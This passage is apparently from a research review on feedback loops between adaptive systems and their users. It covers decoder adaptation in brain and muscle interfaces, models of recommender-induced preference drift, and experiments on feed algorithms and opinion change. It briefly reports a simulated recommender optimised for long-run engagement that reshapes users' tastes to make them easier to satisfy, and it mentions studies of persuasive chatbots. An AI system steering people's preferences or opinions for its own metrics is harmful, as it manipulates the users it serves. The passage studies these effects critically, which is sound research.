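Three women took part, including the thesis's author. Each did 40 sessions over ten days, contracting her wrist muscles to move a cursor to targets. The decoder stayed fixed in half the sessions. In the other half, the program deleted it after every set of 20 targets and trained a new one on that set alone. Each set contained about 80 seconds of reaching and resting, so the updates came about as often as SmoothBatch's, but each one replaced the whole decoder.

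The participants performed better with the fixed decoder. The novice improved markedly over the ten days with a fixed decoder trained on a full set of data. With the adapting decoder, even the most experienced participant remained erratic. These results are evidence against completely retraining the decoder every few minutes, although three people are too few to show how large the effect usually is.

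The evidence for chaos is much weaker. Al-Tahir plotted each set's score against the previous one, a form of Poincaré map, and compared the plots with those from simulated systems. Some resembled plots of systems that switch between good and bad states. But fatigue, shifting electrodes and ordinary noise can also make scores fluctuate, and a decoder trained on 20 targets will itself vary from set to set. 120 scores per person for each type of decoder aren't enough to rule out these explanations.

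The most conspicuous failure in the experiment also counts against the explanation, because it happened when only one of the two learners was adapting. On the eighth day, with a fixed decoder, the novice's performance dropped sharply for reasons the thesis couldn't identify. Chaos in such loops is possible in principle, as Piliouras and Yu proved for groups of predictors. To demonstrate it here, researchers would have to show that nearly identical starting conditions lead to rapidly diverging behaviour, which is hard to arrange with people.

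### Does the decoder need to keep adapting?

Merel, Pianto and colleagues (2015) argue in *Encoder-Decoder Optimization for Brain-Computer Interfaces* that, in principle, the interface doesn't need to adapt while its user learns. They treat co-adaptation as a search for the best encoder-decoder pair, in which the user improves the encoder and the machine improves the decoder. If engineers can calculate that pair in advance, they can give the user its decoder and keep it fixed. Under the paper's assumptions, co-adaptation can't do better than a well-chosen fixed decoder whose user learns optimally.

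The approach requires engineers to know what the user is trying to optimise and which signals the user can learn, which is a lot to assume. Merel and colleagues acknowledge that it could fail if engineers are wrong about either, but note that co-adaptive decoders are also hard to tune without this knowledge.

Recent muscle interfaces give the argument some practical support. In *Is User Calibration Still Necessary for Continuous Myoelectric Control?*, Hariri, Englehart and Scheme (2026) compared six general controllers, trained on recordings from 306 other people, with three calibrated for each user. Sixteen people used all nine to steer a cursor to targets. On prerecorded signals, the best of the calibrated controllers identified 90.6% of gestures correctly and the best general one 73.1%, averaged over the types of gesture. But in actual use, the two kinds had similar completion rates, and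 the general controllers produced straighter and steadier paths.

Users can evidently correct for many of a decoder's mistakes when they see the cursor move. The result may slightly overstate how well the general controllers perform, since people practised with one of them for up to five minutes beforehand. The session also lasted only about an hour, and all the participants were able-bodied. Still, an interface that starts with a good enough general decoder needs less of the rapid early adaptation that can unsettle its user.

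Implanted brain interfaces have a stronger reason to keep adapting, because the signals they record change over time. Wilson, Stein and colleagues note in *Long-term unsupervised recalibration of cursor-based intracortical brain–computer interfaces* that these interfaces need frequent recalibration as the changes accumulate. If the decoder stays fixed while the signals drift, the same intention moves the cursor differently from one week to the next. Updating the decoder to cancel the drift keeps the interface the same for the user, so it should help learning.

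### Menus, keyboards and exoskeletons

A menu that moves frequently used items to the top also involves two learners, since its users remember where things are. Suppose each promotion saves a tenth of a second per use, but the user's first three searches for the item each take an extra 1.5 seconds. The user makes up the lost 4.5 seconds after 45 uses. If the menu rearranges itself every day, someone who uses the item ten times a day will never make up that time.

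People do adapt to text interfaces that learn, and this can help. *X2T* (2022) describes a typing interface that learns from user feedback. The interface did worse when it was trained and tested on inputs people had produced for an ordinary version than on inputs they had produced for the learning one. So people had changed how they gave input, and the change improved the results. *Toward Neuroadaptive Communication Interfaces* (2026) proposes a speech and language aid that keeps a slowly changing profile of the user and a faster record of recent performance. Its display would initially change only between messages, so that it never shifts while someone is reading a sentence. This is a sensible precaution, but the paper is a proposal and doesn't show that the precaution works.

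When a program tunes an exoskeleton, the effect of a setting is hard to separate from the effect of practice. Suppose the program tries one assistance setting on Monday and another on Tuesday, and the wearer uses 5% less energy on Tuesday. The second setting may be better, or the wearer may have improved with another day of practice. To separate these effects, the program has to return to earlier settings or test them in random order. If it chooses a setting too early, it will choose the best one for a beginner, which may not be the best for an experienced wearer.

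For muscle-controlled arm exoskeletons, *Myoelectric Control for Upper-Limb Exoskeletons* (2026) recommends calibrating and validating the decoder before tuning the rest of the controller, so that fewer things change at once. The review lists online tuning that accounts for human adaptation and the stability of the whole loop as open questions.

### A fast start, then slower changes

The evidence best supports adapting fast at first and then slowing down, though each experiment covered only part of that schedule. Shanechi and colleagues showed that rapid early updates help, and then froze the decoder. The work that Dadarlat and colleagues review supports continuity during the days that follow. The middling rates of Müller and colleagues and the "slow" rate of Madduri and colleagues suit the opening phase, when the user can't yet steer well. None of these experiments compared a decoder whose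 adaptation slows with one that adapts at a constant middling rate and then retested the users weeks later.

De Santis and Mussa-Ivaldi (2020) used a similar schedule within one session in *Guiding functional reorganization of motor redundancy using a body-machine interface*, where 20 people steered a cursor by moving their arms. The mapping from arm to cursor stayed fixed for ten of them. For the other ten, it gradually rotated towards the movements they were making, until the experimenters froze it for the last of the 18 minutes of practice. The group with the adapting mapping made fewer movements that didn't affect the cursor. They were also no worse at a new tracking task afterwards, so the adaptation hadn't tied their skill to the task they had practised.

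De Santis and Mussa-Ivaldi used a constant learning rate rather than a running average of all past data, whose updates shrink until it stops responding to new behaviour. An interface in permanent use would have the same problem when its signals drift, so its learning rate should fall to a low level but not to zero.

A control interface shouldn't adapt as fast as possible, even in the opening phase. With Madduri and colleagues' slow setting, only about 1% of the initial decoder is left after five minutes, which is fast enough for most purposes. Their fast setting replaced the initial decoder sooner, but tracking was worse from the beginning.

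After that, the right rate depends on what is changing. A decoder that replaces 10% of itself once a day takes about ten days to get most of the way to a new settled state, which gives the user time to learn the mapping as it changes. That is far too slow if the electrodes shift overnight. In that case, a quick recalibration that restores the previous day's mapping would disturb the user less than leaving the decoder alone.

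## What happens to preferences when a recommender treats them as fixed?

In mathematical models, a recommender that treats tastes as fixed can measure them correctly while changing them, because its estimate follows the changes its recommendations cause. Depending on what the modeller assumes about people, tastes can even out, lock onto one kind of item, swing back and forth or return to where they began. These results come from equations and simulated users, so they show only what could happen on a real platform.

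### A good fit to a moving taste

Lankireddy and colleagues study a bandit recommender, which learns from the user's response to each item it tries. They model the user's taste as a list of numbers, one for each property an item can have, and each item has a matching list. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives the user's liking for the item. Each recommendation moves the taste a small step towards the recommended item. However, after every response, the recommender refits its estimate of the taste to all past responses, giving old and new ones equal weight, which makes sense only if the taste never changes.

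A parameter, a, sets how strongly the recommender exploits what it has learned. The recommender shows each item with probability proportional to exp(a × estimated liking). At a = 0 it picks items at random, and as a increases, it more often picks the item with the highest estimate.

Suppose a feed has only cooking and travel clips, and a viewer's liking is 0.6 for cooking and 0.4 for travel. (These numbers are invented.) The feed has estimated both correctly, and a is 3. Cooking clips then make up 65% of the feed, which pulls the viewer's liking for them towards 0.65. As the estimate catches up with each change in liking, the share of cooking clips rises to 71%, then 77%, then 84%, and levels off at about 93%. If a is 1 instead, cooking clips make up only 55% of the feed, and the viewer gradually loses the preference for cooking.

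If the feed adapts much faster than the viewer, its estimate of the viewer's taste stays nearly right throughout. Lankireddy and colleagues show that at every resting point of a single user and the recommender, the estimate equals the user's taste exactly, and the only remaining prediction error is random noise in the responses. An engineer who compared the predictions with the data would find nothing to correct. In performative prediction terms, each resting point is a stable point.

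The guarantee is weaker when many users share one model. An exact fit then requires extra conditions, such as the model having as many user features as there are users. Users also influence one another's tastes through the shared estimate, and the most frequent visitors have the most influence.

### How early clicks select a taste

Lankireddy and colleagues prove that there is exactly one resting point if a is below 2/‖W‖², where W is the grid of item vectors and ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. For the two kinds of clip, ‖W‖ is 1, so the threshold is a = 2. Below it, every viewer ends up liking cooking and travel equally, whatever they liked at first. Above it, there are three resting points: an even split, a taste mostly for cooking, and a taste mostly for travel. As a grows, the feed at each lopsided resting point gets closer to showing only one kind of clip.

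The thesis illustrates this with three items, one of which is a blend of the other two. Three simulated users with different starting tastes end up with the same tastes at a = 7, but with different tastes at a = 8. (One sentence in the thesis gives these values as 0.7 and 0.8, evidently a misprint.) The theorem guarantees a single resting point in this example only when a is below 1, so its threshold can be much stricter than necessary.

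When there are several resting points, two viewers who start with identical tastes can end up at different ones by chance. The recommender averages over all past responses, so the first response gets a weight of one half in the update and the thousandth a weight of about one thousandth. A few chance clicks on travel clips during the first evening can fill the feed with more travel, and the viewer's taste may shift towards travel before later clicks correct the estimate.

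### What the relative speed changes

The thesis uses ρ for how fast the user's taste changes relative to the recommender's estimate. When ρ is above 1, the user changes faster, so ρ corresponds to the speed ratio r. Here ρ is fixed, whereas the two-timescale theorems assume that the gap between the two speeds keeps widening.

In simulations with ρ at 0.01, the estimate follows the taste so closely that their paths overlap. With ρ at 10, the two take very different paths but end at the same point as they do with ρ at 0.01. Lankireddy and colleagues conclude that relative speed does not affect the set of possible long-term tastes. This is correct, because ρ drops out of the equations that define the resting points.

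A resting point is stable if the user and the recommender return to it after a small disturbance. Not every resting point is stable, contrary to the thesis's Theorem 3.2. If some viewers drift towards cooking and others towards travel, there must be a boundary between them, and in the two-clip example the even split lies on it.

The following linearisation, worked out here, shows which resting points are stable. Let m be a small change in the estimate and h a small change in the taste, both measured from a resting point. Along any direction in which the two reinforce each other without mixing with other directions,

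m′ = −m + h

h′ = ρ(g m − h)

These have the same form as the equations for the cooking feed, and g is the loop gain. Formally, g is an eigenvalue of a W(diag(p) − pp′)W′, where p lists the probabilities of showing each item, diag(p) is the matrix with those probabilities on its diagonal, and the primes on p and W mean transpose. This is a times the variance of the recommended items in that direction. The growth rates, x, of a small disturbance solve

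x² + (1 + ρ)x + ρ(1 − g) = 0

A variance can't be negative, so g can't be negative either. As in the cooking feed, the growth rates are then always real, which rules out oscillation, and both are negative exactly when g is below 1, for any value of ρ.

The thesis reaches a different result because the matrix in its proof has a zero where the term containing g belongs. An earlier proof in the thesis calculates a nonzero value for the relevant derivative. The theorem about the number of resting points doesn't depend on this mistake.

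For the two kinds of clip, g at the even split is a/2, so the even split becomes unstable at a = 2, where the lopsided resting points also appear. At a = 3, g is 1.5 at the even split but only about 0.39 at the lopsided points. A feed that is 93% cooking has so little variety that a small error in the estimate barely changes what the viewer gets, which is why a taste is hard to shift after it has locked in.

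Speed can't prevent lock-in, but it can affect which taste wins. Suppose the viewer leans slightly towards cooking, while early noise has given the recommender a slight lean towards travel. The same equations show how much each lean affects the outcome near the even split when a is 3.

| ρ | Faster side | Growth rate of a small lean | Weight of the recommender's lean, if the viewer's counts as 1 |
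|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Recommender | 0.005 | 0.015 |
| 1 | Neither | 0.22 | 1.2 |
| 10 | Viewer | 0.44 | 10.4 |

If the leans are equally strong, a fast recommender corrects its error and the viewer locks in to cooking. If the viewer is the fast one, their taste adjusts to the error before the recommender corrects it, and they lock in to travel. As with the decoder and its user, the slower side moves less, so its starting point has more influence. The thesis compared speeds using a = 3 with the three-item catalogue, well below the level at which its simulated users separated, so it could not have shown this effect.

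Speed also determines whether lock-in happens soon enough to matter. In the thesis, both sides take ever smaller steps, so each unit of time in the equations corresponds to about a 2.7-fold increase in the number of interactions. At ρ = 1, a small lean doubles when the number of interactions has grown 22-fold. At ρ = 0.01, the number would have to grow by a factor of about 10⁶¹, so lock-in from a nearly even taste would never be seen. With steps of constant size, as in a feed that gradually discounts old clicks, the same lean doubles in about 1.4 times the viewer's response time. If people's tastes harden with experience, a theorem about where those tastes eventually settle can therefore be useless for predicting the next ten years.

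### When tastes stay fixed and people leave

A recommender can harm the people it serves badly even if their tastes never change. In the music model of Shashidhar and colleagues, poor recommendations slowly drive listeners away, while the recommender adapts quickly enough to stay close to the best fit for its current visitors. If niche listeners visit a little less, they supply less of the data, so the fit shifts towards mainstream listeners and niche listeners get worse recommendations.

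Shashidhar and colleagues derive a threshold, p*, for the mainstream share of the user base. When the share is above p*, niche visits fall while mainstream visits rise. If p* doesn't rise as this happens, niche listeners eventually disappear. The threshold depends on how often each group visits and how easily the recommender can tell them apart. If the two groups' features point in clearly different directions, both groups stay. The model also rules out losing both groups, because a recommender fitted to the current visitors can't do worse than guessing for both groups at once.

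In the paper's baseline simulation, niche listeners disappear when the mainstream share of users is 0.5 and stay when it is 0.25. A group doesn't have to be a minority to disappear, since niche listeners make up half of all users in the first case. The paper gives the threshold p* as 0.35 for this simulation, although its own formula gives about 0.46 with the starting values. Both figures lie between 0.25 and 0.5, so either is consistent with the two outcomes.

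An operator who judges the system by its first few months can also wrongly expect to keep everyone. In another simulation with a mainstream share of 0.5, p* starts at about 0.53 and both groups visit more often at first. But mainstream visits grow faster, which lowers p*. When p* reaches 0.49, niche visits begin to fall, and they keep falling until the niche listeners are gone.

The paper also uses about 410 million interactions from a commercial music platform, where users counted as having left if they logged nothing for 30 days in a row. Close to half of the users who mostly played niche music left, compared with a quarter of those who mostly played popular music. Shashidhar and colleagues then fitted their model's groups to the data and simulated the fitted model, and niche listeners again disappeared.

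The logs show that the two groups left at different rates, but not that the feedback loop caused the difference. Niche listeners may have had better alternatives elsewhere, or the catalogue may have lacked what they wanted. The simulation shows only that the platform's data meet the model's conditions for losing niche listeners. A stronger test would be to forecast how the departure rates change after the operator alters the recommender. Shashidhar and colleagues suggest equalising the two groups' error rates, which reduced the bias in their experiments.

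Like drifting tastes, departures can raise measured accuracy, because users who get poor recommendations generate less and less data. To distinguish either effect from real improvement, an operator would need to track the users who have left and what current users used to like.

### The assumed psychology decides the result

Lankireddy and colleagues' results depend on the assumption that people come to like whatever they see. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022) calls this mere exposure and compares it with two other rules from psychology. The outcomes differ across these rules even when the recommender is the same.

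| Rule | How the taste moves | What happens if the recommender always shows the item with the top score |
|---|---|---|
| Mere exposure | Towards every item on the screen | The taste locks in to one item |
| Operant conditioning | Towards items that are better than expected and away from those that are worse | The taste grows, collapses and grows again |
| Hedonic adaptation | Back to a personal baseline | The taste returns to the baseline |

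Under mere exposure, a change in the feed shifts taste in the same direction, so the loop gain is positive. The loop gain is zero under hedonic adaptation alone, because recommendations don't affect taste, and treating tastes as fixed eventually becomes correct.

Operant conditioning can push either way. A viewer who enjoys a cooking clip more than expected comes to like cooking more, so the recommender shows more of it. Expectations, which are an average of past ratings, then catch up. Once they match the viewer's enjoyment, one slightly disappointing clip makes the viewer like cooking less. The next clip is then even further below expectations, and the viewer becomes completely bored. Expectations eventually fall far enough for something to be a pleasant surprise again. (The printed formula for surprise has its sign reversed, so anyone who reuses the model should follow the text.)

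Curmei and colleagues repeated the simulations with a recommender that had direct access to users' tastes and got the same patterns, so estimation errors are not the cause. But they know of no evidence in psychology for such oscillations. They treat the oscillations as a prediction to test on a real platform, and possibly as a sign that their formula is wrong.

Laboratory evidence supports each of the underlying effects but doesn't show which one dominates in a feed. In one experiment that Curmei and colleagues cite, each extra exposure to a product's shape raised its rating by 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. In another, people's enjoyment of a song fell by 15 points out of 100 between ten seconds and one minute in. Both effects could easily occur in the same listener, in opposite directions and at different speeds.

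Boredom makes the loop gain negative. *Understanding Fashion Cycles as a Social Choice* (2010) models a person who repeatedly chooses one of several items, such as restaurants. Each item has a base value, and boredom lowers it in proportion to the person's memory of using the item. Suppose one restaurant is worth 10 and another 8, and eating at either one lowers its value by 3 the next night. The diner will alternate between them forever, even without a recommender. A platform that sees this pattern in its logs therefore cannot assume that its algorithm caused it.

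A recommender can introduce oscillations of its own. If the viewer in the two-clip example moved away from what the feed showed rather than towards it, g would change sign in the linearisation. The even split would then be stable for every a and ρ, but with a at 3, the feed and the viewer would overshoot it and swing back whenever ρ was between about 0.13 and 7.9.

*Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (Dean and Morgenstern, 2022) assumes instead that people's reactions depend on what they already think. Their tastes move towards items they like and away from items they dislike, which is called biased assimilation. The model represents tastes and items as directions, and liking runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for identical ones. If the recommender keeps showing one item, the user's taste converges to that item if they initially liked it at all, and to its exact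 opposite if they disliked it. Suppose each showing moves the taste by a tenth of the liking. An initial liking of 0.1 then rises above 0.9 after 32 showings, and an initial liking of −0.1 falls below −0.9 just as quickly.

To maximise ratings in this model, the recommender only has to find something the user likes slightly and repeat it. Dean and Morgenstern therefore ask whether it can instead keep tastes where they started, and they prove that it nearly can if the catalogue is varied enough. It does this by showing a mix of items whose pulls on the user's taste cancel out on average. For example, if a user's taste points midway between two items that are 60 degrees apart, showing each half the time leaves the average taste unchanged, and the user still likes both quite well. The recommender has to know the initial taste to do this, but Dean and Morgenstern also give conditions under which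 it can infer that taste from the user's reactions, even though those reactions are already changing.

Opinions can also split without biased assimilation. *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations* (Rossi, Polderman and Frasca, 2019) models a reader whose opinion lies between −1 and 1, and news articles that each take one of the two extreme positions. The reader's new opinion is a weighted average of their original opinion, their current one and the article's position. Every headline influences them equally, whether or not they agree with it. Confirmation bias affects only their clicks, as they are more likely to click on articles that match their opinion. The recommender usually shows whichever position has the higher click rate so far.

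A reader might start with an opinion of 0.3 and give a weight of 0.15 to that original opinion, 0.7 to their current opinion and 0.15 to the article. If the recommender shows the less successful position 5% of the time, Rossi and colleagues' formulas predict an average opinion of 0.6 when the positive position is more successful and −0.3 when the negative one is. Random articles would lead to 0.15. Early clicks can therefore reverse the opinion of someone who was mildly in favour, although in one simulation the recommender first favoured negative articles and later switched.

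Rossi and colleagues also calculate how many clicks the platform gains. The reader clicks on 77% of articles if the positive side wins and 63.5% if the negative side does, compared with 50% of random articles. Raising the share of the less successful position from 5% to 25% reduces the positive outcome from 0.6 to 0.4 and clicks from 77% to 60%. In this model, the operator can't reduce the distortion of opinion without losing clicks.

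This reader never reaches an extreme opinion because their original opinion keeps pulling them back. Some models leave out this pull. Lankireddy and colleagues describe a 2021 model by Kalimeris and colleagues in which users shift gradually towards the recommendations of a system similar to matrix factorisation. Engagement rises, tastes become less diverse and echo chambers form. Curmei and colleagues criticise some models of amplification for predicting that interest in a type of content will grow without limit, which is implausible. They criticise others because the recommender's estimate changes the user's taste directly, although in reality it can only do so through what the user sees. A prediction of radicalisation may therefore depend more on the choice of formula than on anything known about people.

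### Estimating and penalising the shift

Because the drift rule matters so much, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes learning it from data instead of assuming one. A neural network is trained on records of what a platform showed people and what they chose. It estimates a user's current tastes from their history, and it is trained so that those estimates predict the user's next choice. The operator can then simulate a new recommender before deploying it. At each step of the simulation, the network predicts a choice, adds it to the simulated history and updates its estimate of the user's tastes.

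Carroll and colleagues judge the predicted shift by comparing it with "safe shifts", changes that the operator already trusts. The simplest is no change from the initial tastes, which is also Dean and Morgenstern's goal. Another is the change that a random recommender would produce, which approximates having no recommender. The penalty is the difference between how much people value their choices with their new tastes and how much they would have valued the same choices with the safe tastes. For example, if someone now rates their evening's viewing 9 but would have rated it 4 with the safe tastes, the penalty is 5.

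Carroll and colleagues tested this by running three recommenders on simulated users. One used reinforcement learning to maximise long-run engagement, which gives it an incentive to make people easier to satisfy. It pushed everyone's tastes towards the same point. A myopic recommender, which optimised only for current tastes, did the same to a lesser degree. The third was trained with the penalty. On their measure, the long-run recommender scored 35% worse than the myopic one, which scored 40% worse than the penalised one. The learned network's predictions were almost as good as those made with the simulation's true rules.

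The myopic recommender changed people's tastes even though it had no incentive to, and this result matters most for systems that treat tastes as fixed. Limiting a system to short-term goals removes one incentive to manipulate people, but it doesn't remove the feedback loop between the system's recommendations and people's tastes.

The method would be harder to test on real platforms because it assumes that the operator knows how tastes translate into choices, and the network can predict reactions to a new recommender only if the old data are varied enough. If poor recommendations drove people away, as in the music model, the data will also under-represent them.

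Random recommendations aren't a neutral baseline either. In Lankireddy and colleagues' model, they move every user's taste to the average of the catalogue, and in Rossi and colleagues' example, they halve a reader's opinion from 0.3 to 0.15. A penalty based on random recommendations would count these changes as safe. But a penalty based on initial tastes would also discourage a recommender from helping someone discover jazz. Curmei and colleagues show that the usual measures, engagement and diversity, can't settle which baseline to use. Their recommender deliberately kept moving mere-exposure users' tastes in one direction, yet it scored higher on both measures than the standard method, which gives the best trade-off between the two when tastes are fixed.

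## How fast do people's habits and opinions change in measured studies?

People change what they click within minutes of hearing how a recommender works. In one experiment on X, they changed whom they followed and some of their political opinions within seven weeks. These are the times by which a change was visible, not response times. To measure a response time, researchers have to follow people until they stop changing, and most experiments survey them only once, at the end. Models of how tastes drift therefore still use guesses for the speed of change.

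### Likes as messages to the algorithm

Recommenders usually treat a like as information about the song. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested whether people also use likes to steer the algorithm. Someone might also skip a song they enjoy to avoid a week of similar ones.

The experimenters recruited 750 people online and analysed the data from 657. Each person used a custom music player for two five-minute sessions. In the first, everyone behaved as they would on Spotify. Just before the second, some people read that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, others read that it would give more weight to listening time, and the rest got no new information. Half of the participants also expected personal recommendations at the end, while the other half believed the study was about the general population's taste. The player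 in fact picked every song at random, so differences in behaviour could not come from differences in the music.

In the second session, people who had read about likes rated 11.7 songs on average, and people who had read about listening time rated 6.4. The group given no new information was about halfway between. The change therefore appeared within five minutes. People who expected recommendations gave 3.6 more ratings than people who didn't, and skipped three more songs in the first five seconds.

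The participants may only have been doing what they thought the experimenters wanted. Cen and colleagues reply that the listening-time group cut its ratings although its instructions never mentioned ratings, and that the promise of recommendations also increased clicks on controls that no instructions mentioned. The increase in clicks is convincing evidence that people act with future recommendations in mind. The effect of the information is harder to interpret. If people changed their ratings to steer the algorithm, the information should have mattered most to those who expected recommendations, but the experimenters found no strong evidence of this, which they called surprising. Some of the change may come from habits formed on Spotify or from compliance.

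Participants in this experiment were also given a description of the algorithm, so the five minutes measures only how long they took to act on it. A real platform doesn't announce that its ranking now depends more on listening time, and the experiment didn't test how long users would take to infer this from what they see.

Still, the result extends the finding from the cursor game, where people learned to lead a fast machine by watching a bar that already reflected its response. The music player didn't respond until the end, so people acted on a theory instead. Users can evidently try to lead a feed that responds too slowly for trial and error, although their theory may be wrong. Nearly half of the participants reported doing something like this on the platforms they use, and some kept separate accounts for different moods. People over 35 also responded to both the information and the promise.

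### Twenty-three minutes of slanted video

In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), Liu, Hu and colleagues built a copy of YouTube's interface and ran four experiments with 8,883 people. In three of them, people watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose each later video from four recommendations, watching up to five in all. A balanced algorithm recommended two videos from each side of the debate, while a slanted one recommended three from the same side as the last video and one from the other. Sessions lasted 23 minutes on average.

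People's viewing choices changed immediately. The slanted algorithm raised the share of liberal videos among liberals' choices by 6 percentage points and lowered it among conservatives' choices by 12. However, the choices of someone picking at random would have shifted by about 12 points just because different videos were on offer. A platform could therefore record a shift of this size even if nobody's tastes had changed.

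Attitudes barely changed. On a policy scale from 0 to 1, most effects of the algorithm were indistinguishable from zero, although the experiments were large enough to detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04. Both exceptions came from the third experiment, where the slanted algorithm made conservatives 0.03 more conservative and moved moderates who had started with a conservative video by 0.05. The fourth experiment assigned some people increasingly extreme videos, but this didn't produce the predicted radicalisation either.

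Opinions can move within a 23-minute session. In the same experiments, moderates' attitudes depended on which side the first video came from, and the estimated effects were two or three times the smallest algorithmic effect that the experiments could detect. Changing one recommendation in four was probably too weak an intervention to move opinions much. Liu and colleagues say explicitly that their design cannot show whether weak interventions add up over months. They also surveyed people right after the session, so there is no evidence about how long even the small effects lasted.

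YouTube adapts quickly by comparison. The Brighter Side of News' *YouTube's algorithm isn't radicalizing people, study finds* describes an experiment in which bots with a history of partisan viewing switched to moderate videos. The sidebar's recommendations became moderate after about 30 videos, while the homepage took longer. At the pace of the viewers in the 23-minute sessions, 30 videos take a little over two hours. If someone watches an hour a day and their political opinions take weeks to settle, the sidebar adapts faster than their opinions do.

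### Follows that outlast the feed

In 2023, X users could choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological feed of posts from the accounts they followed. For *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid users in the United States to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. The main sample contains 4,965 people. About a quarter had used the chronological feed beforehand, so the experiment could test the effects of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off.

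| Difference after seven weeks | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Combined opinions on policy and current news, in the conservative direction | +0.12 standard deviations | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Considers the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 points | −1.0 (not significant) |
| Negative view of Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 points | −0.8 (not significant) |
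| Follows conservative accounts | +3.7 points | +0.2 (not significant) |

A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread, and 0.12 of one is a small shift. The changes in opinion came mainly from Republicans and independents. Neither switch had a significant effect on which party people identified with or on their hostility towards the other party.

Switching the algorithm off for seven weeks did not move opinions back. A small sample alone does not explain this, because 3,759 people started on the algorithmic feed, about three times as many as started on the chronological one. The published P value implies a 95% interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06 for the effect on combined opinions, which rules out a reversal close to 0.12.

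Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. The algorithm promoted conservative activists, and some users began to follow them. After seven weeks with the algorithm, people's chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. Someone who then turned the algorithm off would still see those accounts until they unfollowed them.

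If this is right, the behaviour changes within seven weeks in one direction but takes longer to change back, and may never do so, whereas the equations for the cooking feed use the same speed in both directions. Slowing or freezing the ranking afterwards would not undo the change, because the follow lists would keep supplying the same posts. The platform would have to prompt people to review whom they follow, or give less weight to follows that its own recommendations produced.

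The evidence for persistence is indirect because the experimenters never switched the algorithm on and then off for the same people. They compared two groups that had chosen different feeds before the study. People who had chosen the chronological feed were older, more educated and keener on news. Reweighting the data to balance such traits did not change the result, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, could explain part of the asymmetry. People who had deliberately avoided the algorithm may react to it more strongly than people who never thought about the setting.

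The seven-week result also reflects the whole feedback loop, not just how quickly people change. X's algorithm kept learning from these users while they adapted to it, and the company could have changed it at any time. Measuring the human response time alone would require an experiment in which the ranking algorithm stayed fixed.

### One week of less hostile posts

Affective polarization means hostility towards people in the opposing party. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to change how much political hostility people saw on X, without the company's help. The extension sent each post to a language model, which checked it for eight features such as partisan animosity and support for undemocratic practices. It moved posts with at least four of these features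 down the feed or, in a parallel experiment, added more such posts. *Science* published the work in November 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, but the figures here come from the preprint.

The 1,256 participants used X normally for three days and then with the changed feed for seven. A day later, they rated how warmly they felt towards the other party, from 0 to 100 degrees. Seeing less hostility made participants 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and seeing more made others 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. Both estimates are imprecise; the 95% interval for the first runs from 0.15 to 4.06. About three quarters of participants noticed no effect on their use of X.

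These numbers are compatible with very different speeds. Suppose warmth closes a constant share of the remaining gap each day, as in the cooking feed. The following figures are this report's own calculations, based on the 2.1 degrees people had moved after a week.

| If the response time is | Share of the change complete after 7 days | Warmth would eventually rise by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | almost all | 2 degrees |
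| 7 days | 63% | 3 degrees |
| 70 days | 10% | 22 degrees |
| 365 days | 2% | 111 degrees |

The last row is impossible on a 100-degree scale, so a week's data can rule out extremely slow change of this kind. But it can't distinguish a response time of one day from one of ten weeks, even though the effects they imply over a year differ by a factor of ten.

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), participants answered the same question throughout the experiment in short surveys inside the feed. The effect in these surveys was slightly larger, averaging 3.2 degrees over the whole week in the group that saw less hostility. The replication files include these answers, so someone could try to fit a curve to them, but each person gave only about 13 answers over ten days, so the daily estimates would be noisy.

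The extension also affected people's mood. When asked in the feed, people who saw less hostility rated their anger 5 points lower out of 100 and their sadness nearly 4 points lower, and the group that saw more rated both higher by about as much. The final survey found no significant effect on emotions, and Piccardi and colleagues infer that the effects were probably short-lived. They may be right, but the survey asked which emotions people associated with social media over the previous week, when their feeds were still changed. Because it relied on people's memory of that week and used a coarser scale, it is weak evidence about how quickly the feelings faded.

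Nobody surveyed the participants again weeks later. An outside researcher told Scientific American that the effects might dissipate or compound over time.

A longer experiment hints that opinions do not keep changing at the rate seen in the one-week experiment. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested several alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 US election. On average, they reduced an index of polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. The most effective ranking, which added posts from a balanced set of news sources, reduced it by 0.044. The difference between people's warmth towards their own party and the other one narrowed by about 1.5 degrees. At the rate of the one-week experiment, warmth would have risen by about 55 degrees in six months, far more than the study found.

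Such effects seem to level off early, but the rankings were different and may have been weaker. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* compares the challenge's result with those of the one-week experiment and an earlier Facebook experiment that reduced polarization by about one degree. Measuring a response time requires applying the same treatment for several different lengths of time, which none of these experiments did.

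Party identity may change even more slowly. The University of St.Gallen, in its summary of the X experiment, suggests that opinions about current issues shift faster than political identities, which may take far longer than a few weeks to change. The experiment is consistent with this, but it is equally consistent with feeds having no effect on party identity.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

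Chatbots that openly try to persuade people can change their opinions within minutes. In US trials that PsyPost describes, conversations of about six minutes moved support for a candidate by nearly four points out of 100. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 18,978 conversations and found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers. The AI systems' advantage came from supplying more information more quickly.

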